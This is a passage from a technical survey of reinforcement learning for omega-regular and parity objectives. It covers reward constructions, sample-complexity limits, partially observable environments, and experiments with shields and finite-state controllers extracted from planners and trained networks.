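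$$a\;\le\; r\;\le\; a+(1-\zeta)f.$$

Suppose one route passes the goal ten times and then ends in a pit. A second route has a 10% chance of ending in a pit at once and otherwise keeps returning to the goal forever. The first route yields $1-\zeta^{10}$ and the second yields 0.9 on average. With $\zeta=0.5$, the first route yields 0.999, so the agent prefers a route that always fails. It prefers the second route only when $\zeta$ is above 0.794. If the first route passed the goal 1,000 times before the pit, $\zeta$ would have to be above 0.9977.

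Hahn and colleagues prove that every environment has such a threshold. In a fully visible environment, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the automaton's state, and there are finitely many such policies. The reward therefore ranks them correctly once $(1-\zeta)f$ is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. But $f$ and the gap depend on the environment, which the agent doesn't know. A very high $\zeta$ is safer but makes the reward rare. With $\zeta=0.9999$, the agent needs 10,000 goal visits on average to receive it.

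If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every $\zeta$ works in theory, because only such policies earn exactly 1. In practice, it is hard to distinguish 0.999 from 1 using samples. In one of their tests, a low $\zeta$ led the learning algorithm to rate a doomed route and a good one equally, so it chose between them at random.

The promise also avoids a problem with an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues, which took a Rabin pair, rewarded its good set and penalized its bad set. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample on a 2×2 board. The agent starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must eventually stay forever in one of the other two cells. Its "go" action moves it along the row or the column, for example with probability 1/2 each. It can succeed by going once and then resting. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two cells. An agent that lands in the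 other cell has to move again and may enter the forbidden corner, so its best chance from the start of reaching the rewarded cell is 2/3.

### Average reward and learning without restarts

A translation from an objective to a reward is incomplete if the reward depends on an unknown threshold. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, look for a translation that works for any transition probabilities. No such translation to discounted reward exists, but they prove that there is one to long-run average reward if the reward can depend on a finite memory of what has happened.

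One example of why memory matters is a car that should visit a gas station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, so the reward can't distinguish them.

The translation must also avoid rewarding the agent for standing still. Suppose it gave a reward of 1 for every step in a region that contains the goal and no traps. In Grid, an agent that pushed against the corner wall forever would then get the full reward. Le and colleagues therefore pick smaller regions in which each state has only one permitted action, such as a trap-free lap through the goal. The average reward is 1 only if the agent eventually commits to one of these regions.

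They also give an algorithm that learns an optimal policy for average reward by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. Together with the translation, this proves that an agent can learn, in the limit, optimal policies for all omega-regular objectives. The proof doesn't give a way to tell when the agent has learned enough to stop.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that learns during a single endless run, without restarts. They assume it can get from every state to every other, which rules out permanent traps. Their method covers "absolute liveness" objectives, which a run meets if everything from some point onward, taken as a run of its own, meets them. The goal-and-trap objective belongs to this class because no finite beginning affects whether a run meets it. Reach-avoid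 does not belong, because entering a trap before the goal is a permanent failure.

Even if the agent can always get out of a trap, the automaton may stay in a failed state forever, for example after a requirement is violated. Parts of the combined model then become unreachable, and the guarantees of standard average-reward algorithms no longer hold. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward that keeps every part reachable, and prove that learning converges to an optimal policy.

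The convergence theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If one of those actions leads to a trap, the agent enters the trap infinitely often while it learns. The endless learning run therefore fails the objective, even though the learned policy meets it.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for any error $\varepsilon$ and risk $\delta$ the user chooses, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples it needs may grow at most polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. This number must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the user doesn't know them.

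Suppose two bridges lead to the goal, and after each visit the agent returns to the start. One bridge is safe. Each time the agent crosses the other, it falls with probability $p$ into a pit it can never leave. The agent sees its state, and during training it can restart after a fall, but it doesn't know which bridge is safe or what $p$ is.

For any $p$ above 0, an agent that uses the rotten bridge forever will fall with probability 1. The right choice succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, even if $p$ is one in a million. Until the agent has seen a fall, the two bridges look the same and it can only guess. A fall takes $1/p$ crossings of the rotten bridge on average, and $N$ crossings all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. To keep the risk of a wrong choice down to $\delta$, the agent therefore needs at least

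$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For a risk of 5%, this is 2,302 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. An agent that doesn't know $p$ never reaches a point where it can safely stop.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derive this bound from a similar pair of environments. They prove that PAC learning is possible for an LTL objective if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run succeeds. "Reach the goal within 100 steps without entering a trap" meets this condition, but the goal-and-trap objective does not, because the agent can still fall into a trap and stay there after reaching the goal any number of times. Objectives that fail the condition can't be PAC-learned even if the learner can test any action in any state.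 Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove the same impossibility for objectives that require the agent never to enter a bad state.

Discounted reward avoids the problem because rare accidents barely change it. If each crossing earns 1 and the discount is 0.99 per crossing, the sound bridge is worth 100, and one that collapses once in a million crossings is worth 99.99. An algorithm that fails to distinguish the two bridges can still be almost optimal.

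The argument depends on the pit being permanent. Suppose instead that the agent can get from every state to every other and that some policy meets the objective. The agent can keep a list of the transitions it has seen. If the list contains a way to keep visiting the goal without traps, it follows that way, and otherwise it moves at random. There are finitely many transitions, so new ones can surprise it only finitely often, and it succeeds with probability 1 without any samples in advance. On the bridges, it would switch after its first fall. (It could still enter traps a great many times before it stops.)

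### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

Yang and colleagues describe four ways around their theorem. The first is to use an objective with a fixed deadline, and the second is to replace LTL with a similar language that has less demanding semantics. The third is to accept whatever error bound the algorithm reaches within its time budget, although this bound may be 1, which is uninformative. The fourth is to know more about the environment.

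A lower bound on the transition probabilities helps an agent judge from samples whether a bridge is safe. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, a rotten bridge survives 300 crossings less than 5% of the time, so after 300 safe crossings the agent can trust the bridge with 95% confidence.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) assumes such a lower bound and also that the agent knows which transitions are possible. Knowing the possible transitions is enough to determine whether the agent can meet a parity objective with probability 1, so it needs samples only for a second aim, a high average reward. In an environment where the agent can keep moving between all the states, some finite-memory policy meets the parity objective with probability 1 while it learns and, with probability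 as close to 1 as we like, achieves nearly the best possible average reward.

In one example, the agent can choose between two actions, and only one leads to the state it must visit infinitely often. The other may give more reward. The agent tries both many times to estimate their rewards. If the other action looks better, the agent plays it for a long stretch, then plays the required action once, and repeats this forever. It gives up less reward when the stretches are longer.

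Traps limit how much such an agent can learn. Křetínský and colleagues describe two good regions separated by a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. Every trip between them passes through this trap, so the agent must eventually stop comparing the regions and commit to one. It may choose the worse region because its samples were misleading, and no policy that meets the objective can rule this out.

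Another kind of knowledge is how long the agent's behavior takes to settle. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) define a policy's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time as the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run visits every state of some recurrent class twice. The environment's recurrence time $T$ is the largest such time over all policies without memory. The rotten bridge makes $T$ large, because an agent that keeps crossing it settles only when it falls. If $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that takes about 3,000 crossings.

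Their algorithm uses $T$ as follows:

1. It treats every action that it has tried fewer than $k$ times in a state as if it led to certain success. For the others, it uses the observed frequencies.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it for $T$ steps from the start. The optimism sends the agent toward actions it hasn't tried enough.
3. It repeats this until the policy can reach only well-tested states within $T$ steps.

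For a suitable $k$, which grows with the square of $T$, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The total number of samples is polynomial in $T$ and the other parameters.

Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one inescapable trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two cells. The combined model had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, their formula for $k$ requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in all, to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy it returned was optimal, so a much smaller number of samples would probably have been enough.

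If $T$ is unknown, Perez and colleagues can bound it using the smallest transition probability, but the bound is loose. For this grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, it gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that such parameters are usually unknown, and drops the fixed deadline. Its algorithm refines its estimates of the parameters in stages and provably approaches an optimal policy for reaching a target. The approach also extends to LTL objectives.

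### What hidden states break

All of these methods run the automaton alongside the environment, so at each step they require information about whether the agent is at the goal, in a trap, or neither. If traps are silent, the agent can't supply this information. In the one-trap version of Grid with silent traps, the agent can't learn which layout it is in from any number of samples, because both layouts give the same signals.

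A simulator can use the locations of the traps to compute the reward during training, but the reward may then reveal those locations to the agent. Suppose the reward is −1 each time the agent hits a silent trap, and the policy receives past rewards as an input. The agent can go right once, see whether it was penalized, and choose the safe route from then on. It succeeds every time in training, but once it no longer receives rewards, its best chance of success is 1/2.

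If the layout stays the same throughout training, the training algorithm will favor the route that works in that layout, even if the reward is hidden from the policy. Drawing a new layout for each run fixes this, and the agent's success rate in training is then at most 1/2, the best it can really achieve. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) avoids leaks through the reward by requiring that it depend only on what the agent observes.

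The one-time reward of Hahn and colleagues has a further problem, even if the goal and the trap have their own signals. In the five-state example, the agent has to wait for more blanks in every round. A policy that always waits for 20 blanks keeps entering the trap forever, about once per million commitments, so it meets the objective with probability 0. But with $\zeta=0.99$, a run usually ends after about 100 goal visits, long before the agent first enters the trap, so this policy earns the reward with probability above 99.99%.

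Raising $\zeta$ doesn't help, because a policy that waits for a few more blanks gets just as much reward and still always fails. In a visible environment, only finitely many policies need to be compared, so some $\zeta$ is high enough. When the state is hidden, the agent may need memory, which makes the number of policies infinite, and there may be no such $\zeta$.

### When a few samples are enough to learn a POMDP

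Hidden states can make learning exponentially slow even with a deadline. Liu and colleagues describe a combination lock in which exactly one sequence of moves leads to a reward. A single wrong move puts the agent on a losing track, but the agent sees the same signals on both tracks until the end. A planner that has the model could find the right sequence immediately, but a learning agent can only try sequences one by one. With four actions and 20 moves, there are 4²⁰ of them, or about 1.1 trillion.

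The lock is hard because the signals carry no information about the state. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues write the signal probabilities as a matrix with a column for each state and a row for each signal. For the wall sensor that fires with probability 0.9 in one cell and 0.2 in the other, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

They require the smallest singular value of this matrix to be at least some $\alpha>0$. This value measures how much of the difference between two beliefs shows up in the signal frequencies. It is 0.69 here, 0.02 for a sensor that fires with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and 0 if both are 0.5. If it is positive, any two beliefs that share no states produce different signal frequencies, and enough samples will show the difference.

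Under this condition, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and signals, the length of each run, and $1/\alpha$. It keeps every model that fits the observations almost as well as the best one, and picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward. It then tries that policy and discards the models that no longer fit. A direct implementation would need a huge amount of computation, because it would search exponentially many models.

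Liu and colleagues call such POMDPs "weakly revealing". In planning, the same term requires that the agent learn its exact state infinitely often. Neither condition implies the other. The wall sensor easily satisfies the learning condition but fails the planning condition, because it never reveals the agent's cell with certainty. The five-state example satisfies only the planning condition, because its "ready" and "unready" states produce the same signals whatever the agent does.

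If there are more states than signals, the condition can't hold for single signals, so Liu and colleagues use sequences of $m$ signals and the actions between them. The sample bound then grows with $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions. They also prove that some POMDPs need about $A^{m-1}$ samples.

This makes the bound useless for large, featureless mazes. On a 31×31 version of the one-trap Grid, two neighboring cells in a far corner look the same until the agent reaches something it can recognize, which takes 29 moves. So $m$ is at least 30, and 4³⁰ is about 10¹⁸. The bound covers the worst case, and a learner that exploited the board's structure could need far fewer samples.

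Learning is a separate problem when the agent can see its own position but not the traps. If each run draws its map from a finite list, the environment is a latent MDP. Liu and colleagues note that some latent MDPs don't meet their condition, and that learning them can take exponentially many samples in the worst case. Learning is easier if, for example, the agent finds out at the end of each run which map it was on.

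### Hidden states, an unknown model and a parity objective

The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers reward over a fixed number of steps, and its sample bound grows with that number. Their condition alone can't give a PAC guarantee for the goal-and-trap objective, because the two bridges satisfy it perfectly, with $\alpha=1$, as does any environment where every state has its own signal.

Searches for results from 2025 and 2026 found no learning guarantee that combines hidden states, an unknown model and a parity objective. The closest works each lack one of these three features. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* requires a known model, Latha and colleagues assume that the sets the probabilities come from are known, and Le and colleagues' guarantee in the limit assumes that the agent sees the state.

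A lower bound on the transition probabilities helps a lot in visible environments, but it doesn't solve the whole problem here. In the undecidability proofs, raising a coin's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.5 + $\eta$, for any $\eta > 0$, turns a POMDP in which every policy fails into one in which some policy succeeds with probability 1, even though no possible transition is rare in either POMDP. An agent that could watch the coin directly would still need about $1/\eta^2$ tosses to distinguish the two. Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the best probability of success.

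A guarantee follows from the earlier theorems if the state is hidden only after training. Suppose a simulator shows the true state and can start from any state. If there are 100 states and four actions, and every possible transition has probability at least 0.05, there are at most 8,000 possible transitions. About 270 samples of each action in each state, or 108,000 in all, will reveal them all with probability above 99%.

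The algorithm of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol can use this list alone to find a finite-memory controller that meets the goal-and-trap objective with probability 1, if one exists. The controller uses only signals, so it can run without the simulator. The guarantee depends on the simulator having the same possible transitions as the real environment.

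## Experiments with trained agents

Researchers can train agents and measure how well they do even without a theorem that guarantees success. Two of the experiments below involve a parity objective. The others test simpler objectives, such as reaching a goal once, but parts of their methods might also work for reaching a goal repeatedly while avoiding traps.

### Three agents and a tiger

Belly and colleagues compared trained agents with their exact algorithm on the four-state tiger problem, in which a tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each time the agent listens, it gets a correct hint with probability 0.80, a wrong hint with probability 0.15, and a signal that reveals the tiger's location with probability 0.05. Opening the safe door leads to a permanent "done" state, and opening the tiger's door leads to a permanent "dead" state.

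The right policy is to listen until the certain signal comes and then open the safe door. This takes 20 listens on average and succeeds with probability 1.

Belly and colleagues trained agents with memoryless versions of A2C, DQN and PPO, three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They gave each agent its current belief support as input, which is all the exact policy needs. In training, a good event gave a reward of 100 and a bad event a penalty of 1. After 10,000 training steps with default settings, they ran 500 simulations of 500 steps each. At every step, they recorded how long a bad event had gone without a later good event to trump it. None of the three agents matched the exact policy, even though Belly and colleagues report putting "moderate effort" into adjusting the rewards and settings.

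The task is tiny, with only five possible inputs to the agent (unsure, tiger on the left, tiger on the right, dead and done). The agent's action matters for only the first three. It has three actions to choose from, so there are 27 meaningfully different deterministic policies, and one of them always succeeds.

A badly chosen reward could explain the failure, but this reward favors the right policy. Belly and colleagues don't do the calculation, but it is short. Take a discount of 0.99, which the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, the software library they used, lists as the default for DQN. An agent that opens a door at once gets the prize half the time, so this is worth 0.5 of the prize. Listening until certain is worth

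$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.05\cdot 0.95^{k-1}\cdot 0.99^{k}=\frac{0.05\cdot 0.99}{1-0.95\cdot 0.99}\approx 0.83$$

of the prize. The small penalty for bad events doesn't change the order. The agents therefore fell short because of their training, and a perfect learner with the same reward and inputs would have found the right policy. (The discount does matter. At 0.95, listening until certain is worth only 0.49 of the prize, so the agent would do better to open a door at once.)

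The agents were trained for only 10,000 steps. In one version of the library, DQN collects 50,000 steps of experience before it starts to learn, so training would have ended before the agent learned anything. Belly and colleagues don't say which version they used. The agent can also open only one door per episode. If the training episodes lasted 500 steps, like the simulations, each agent had 20 episodes and saw the result of at most 20 doors.

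None of the agents had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and would let an agent use the raw signals instead of the belief support. Such an agent might do worse on the actual objective, because the reward favors the right policy only if the agent can't see the hints. If it can, listening once and then opening the door that seems safer is worth 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84 of the prize. The policy with the highest expected prize opens a door once the hints for one side lead by three, or earlier if the certain signal comes. It is worth about 0.96 of the prize, but it kills the agent in about one run in 200, so it doesn't succeed with probability 1. Good training would push a recurrent agent toward this policy.

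Recurrent agents can also need a lot of training. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) tested recurrent and transformer agents on mazes where they had to work out their position. For two of the mazes, the agents needed 256 and 512 parallel copies of the environment to learn effectively. The third maze remained unsolved. These were ordinary reward tasks that did not require the agents to keep returning to the goal forever.

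The tiger comparison is weak evidence about trained agents in general because it covers only one small task. The agent also opens a door only once, so the comparison can't show whether an agent would stop entering traps after a few mistakes. The code is public, but the 2026 slides by Pérez and Vandenhove contain no newer results.

### Patrolling with noisy sensors

Searches of work up to December 2026 found one later test of trained agents on a parity task with hidden states. Chen and colleagues compared REBA, their planner for continuous environments, with four deep reinforcement learning algorithms and four other planners. In the patrol task, an agent moves around a 20×20 arena and must keep visiting three circular goals while avoiding a round hazard in the center and two rectangular obstacles. Its position sensor has a typical error of 0.5 in each direction. A second version adds four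 moving obstacles, which the agent can detect only within a distance of 5. In a third task, the agent must reach one goal in three dimensions without colliding.

Chen and colleagues trained the learning agents on rewards that approximate the task with frequent feedback. They ran each method 20 times per task, and each run in the patrol tasks lasted 500 steps. A patrol run counted as a success if the agent completed one lap without a safety violation.

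| Method | Laps, fixed obstacles | Success, fixed obstacles | Success, moving obstacles | Success, 3D reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN (trained) | 0.0 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| A2C (trained) | 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Recurrent PPO (trained) | 5.2 | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| TRPO (trained) | 7.7 | 95% | 55% | 25% |
| CPOMDP (best other planner) | 9.4 | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| REBA (planner) | 11.0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

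With fixed obstacles, the best trained agent succeeded as often as REBA but completed fewer laps. Their success rates differed when the obstacles moved and the agent could no longer rely on a fixed route. The recurrent agent did worse than TRPO on both patrol tasks, so memory alone didn't make up for other differences between the algorithms. Each task had 20 runs, so a single run changes the success rate by five percentage points.

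This task is closer to the goal-and-trap objective than the tiger problem is, since the agent has to keep coming back to its goals, but it is stricter about hazards, which the agent must never touch. The success rates measure how well the agents do for 500 steps and are of little use for judging endless runs. Each move in the model adds Gaussian noise, which can in principle carry the agent any distance, so every step has at least some fixed, extremely small chance of ending in a hazard. The best probability of success over an infinite run is therefore 0, as with the slipping robot in Grid, even under the more lenient goal-and-trap objective.

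### Shields that block dangerous actions

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, some of them permanent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that prevents permanent mistakes by removing dangerous actions before the agent chooses. The shield tracks the belief support and allows only actions that are certain to keep the belief support in the winning region for a reach-avoid objective. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

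Carr and colleagues tested shields with five learning algorithms on six grid problems from Junges and colleagues. For REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that learns from complete episodes, they counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, and the figures are averages over the six problems.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
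|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. In the last two rows, the agent trained with a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When Carr and colleagues then removed the shield all at once, the agent began making mistakes that the shield had kept it from learning to avoid. When they phased the shield out, the agent encountered a few bad outcomes at a time and learned to avoid them.

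Shields often made learning faster too, because a longer episode gives the agent more chances to find the goal. In the Obstacle maze, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield it can't crash, and it reaches the goal after about 47 steps on average. In Evade, where the agent must get past a faster robot, the shield only raises a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%.

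Without a shield, agents can also learn to be too careful. In Avoid, another task with moving robots, one agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots never reach. Its average reward was −100, while the best policy earns 991. Large trap penalties encourage the same behavior in Grid. When Carr and colleagues let REINFORCE see the full state, it quickly learned the best policy on all six problems, so the hidden state was the main difficulty.

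A shield alone can't make the agent reach the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches it with probability 1 if the agent is "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in each state it keeps visiting. An agent that has settled on one action in a state may not be fair.

A shield can fail to enforce the goal-and-trap objective when the agent is fair. The shield can block only actions that make success impossible, and entering a trap once doesn't do that if the agent can get out again. In the one-trap version of Grid, a goal-and-trap shield would therefore let the agent step on the trap on every lap, even after the agent had located it. A fair agent would step on the trap infinitely often and so fail with probability 1.

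Combining the shield with the automaton that limits trap entries is one way to avoid this problem. With a limit of one entry, the shield would let the agent leave the corner in either direction but block any second entry. A fair agent would then keep returning to the goal and enter at most one trap. Existing methods should need only modest changes to compute such a shield, but Carr and colleagues tested only reach-avoid objectives.

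Computing a shield for a large maze takes a long time. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the maze into regions, compute a shield for each, and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. The table gives the times for Obstacle.

| Board | States | One shield | Shield in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
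| 6×6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| 8×8 | 65 | 18 s | 5 s |
| 10×10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| 20×20 | 401 | out of time | 1,605 s |

Carr and colleagues say their method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based approaches can. Their timings show a smaller gain over a single shield for the whole environment. Across their four problem families, the largest environment they could shield in pieces had 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they could shield whole. This range excludes one Evade board that was too big for them to build in full.

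Splitting the maze can also leave the agent with no allowed action. This happens if the agent could be in either of two regions, and one region's shield allows only "left" while the other's allows only "right". The theorem in the 2025 work still holds for a stuck agent, because it guarantees that the agent never enters a bad state but not that it reaches the goal.

### Controllers learned from a planner

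A shield lets the agent choose among the remaining actions. CPLUS, a tool by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead turns a planner's recommendations into a complete finite controller. It queries the planner, DESPOT, on many short histories and assigns two histories to the same memory state if DESPOT recommends the same actions for both under every continuation tested. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that the resulting controller stays safe.

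Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid where the robot has to stay out of bad cells and inside the walls with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. From the first few answers, CPLUS builds a controller that always goes right. Storm rejects it because the robot leaves the grid after four successful moves, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. CPLUS uses this run to find a history on which the controller and DESPOT choose different actions. The next controller, which has four memory states, goes right three times and then alternates between two safe cells. This succeeds with probability 0.729, so Storm accepts it.

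The next table compares CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's method of exploring beliefs. CPLUS and PAYNT had ten minutes to find a controller that succeeds with the required probability. The card games are small versions of the ones described earlier for multi-environment MDPs.

| Problem | Required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Probability Storm achieved |
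|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 moves right, then down | 0.99 | 139 s, 53 memory states | none found | 1.00 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 0.5 | 45 s, 118 memory states | none found | 0.85 |
| Duplicated card, 4 cards | 0.5 | 225 s, 356 memory states | none found | 0.56 |
| Duplicated card, 5 cards | 0.5 | none found | none found | 0.51 |
| Cheese maze | 0.8 | 8 s, 14 memory states | 0.01 s, 1 memory state | 0.99 |
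| 10×10 grids with holes | 0.5 | 2 of 5 grids | 5 of 5 grids | 0 |

CPLUS does best when the controller needs a lot of memory, as in the long hallway, where the agent has to count its moves. PAYNT is much faster when a single memory state is enough. Storm does well on the card games but fails on the grids with holes, because its policy isn't guaranteed to stay safe once the agent leaves the part of the belief space that Storm has explored.

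The grids with holes also show that safety alone is a weak requirement. All safe cells look the same to the robot, so a deterministic controller with one memory state makes the same move in each of them. It can stay safe forever only by ending up pushing against a wall, which fully solves the safety problem but fails the goal-and-trap objective.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested threshold safety, reach-avoid, and reaching a target within a fixed number of steps. The final check would also work for reaching a goal repeatedly while avoiding traps, because it would only need to examine the controller's recurrent classes. Correcting a controller that fails the check is harder. An unsafe run is a finite path, so CPLUS can search it for the action that went wrong. When a controller never reaches its goal, the evidence may be an infinite path or a whole section of the Markov chain.

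One could replace the goal-and-trap objective with a stricter safety requirement, such as returning to the goal at least every 20 steps and entering at most one trap in total. Any violation then happens after finitely many steps, so CPLUS could look for a controller in its usual way. This would suit the one-trap version of Grid. It wouldn't work in Hallway, because a long enough series of failed actions will eventually make the robot miss any deadline.

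The planner's advice may also be poor for long tasks. DESPOT maximizes discounted reward, and these tests used a discount of 0.95, at which the tiger agent would open a door immediately. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may be more sensitive to the choice of discount.

### Controllers extracted from trained networks

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) present Lexpop, a tool that trains a recurrent network with PPO on a fast simulator, which can run many copies of the model in parallel. Lexpop then builds a small finite controller that imitates the network, and Storm calculates exactly how well that controller performs. The network's own performance can only be estimated from simulations, because its memory consists of continuous numbers.

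Lexpop can extract the controller in two ways. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges sampled runs of the network in a tree and merges branches after which the network seems to behave the same way. SIG, which Hudák and colleagues developed, trains a second network whose memory is limited to a chosen number of states.

The baseline was SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly from the model. Both tools had about 30 minutes. The first three rows show probabilities of reaching a target, and the last two show rewards, where higher is better. The extracted controllers are from SIG and have three memory states each.

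| Problem | States | SAYNT | Trained network | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |

The trained network is clearly better than SAYNT on the three largest problems, and the controller keeps most of this advantage. On the smaller problems, SAYNT benefits from access to the full model. Training can therefore help even when a complete model is available, because the model may be too large to solve directly.

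Lexpop can also train one controller for a whole set of models, when the agent doesn't know which of them it faces. It first trains on one model and extracts a controller. It then finds the model in the set on which this controller does worst, adds it to the training models, and continues training. When Hudák and colleagues added random models instead, training on a drone problem became unstable and the worst-case result was much lower.

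Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with RFPG, which improves a controller by calculating gradients over the full state space. On a drone problem with 3,200 models, Lexpop's controllers reached the target with probability 0.59 in the worst model, and RFPG's with probability 0.01. On a problem with 400 models of moving obstacles, the worst-case reward was −87 for Lexpop and −2,114 for RFPG. But RFPG was so slow on these two problems that they had to limit it to one memory state. RFPG did slightly better than Lexpop on smaller models, scoring 299 to Lexpop's 295 on 6,000 versions of a rover problem with only 86 states.

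These sets of models are far larger than Grid's two layouts, so they test acting in an unknown environment much better. But the objective is still to reach a target or collect reward on the way, and the run is effectively over once the agent arrives. A success rate that is excellent for one trip may be useless for an endless series of trips. If a controller succeeded with probability 0.99 on each trip and every failure were permanent, it would complete 100 trips only 37% of the time.

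As with CPLUS, the final check could cover the goal-and-trap objective, for one model or for each model in a set. The extracted controllers might fail this check because SIG's network gives a probability for each action, and such networks rarely output exactly zero. Even a one-in-a-million chance of stepping onto a trap beside the route would lower the probability of meeting the objective to 0, while hardly affecting the scores in the table. One could set very small probabilities to zero before the check, or use Alergia, which estimates its probabilities from the actions the network took in the sampled runs.
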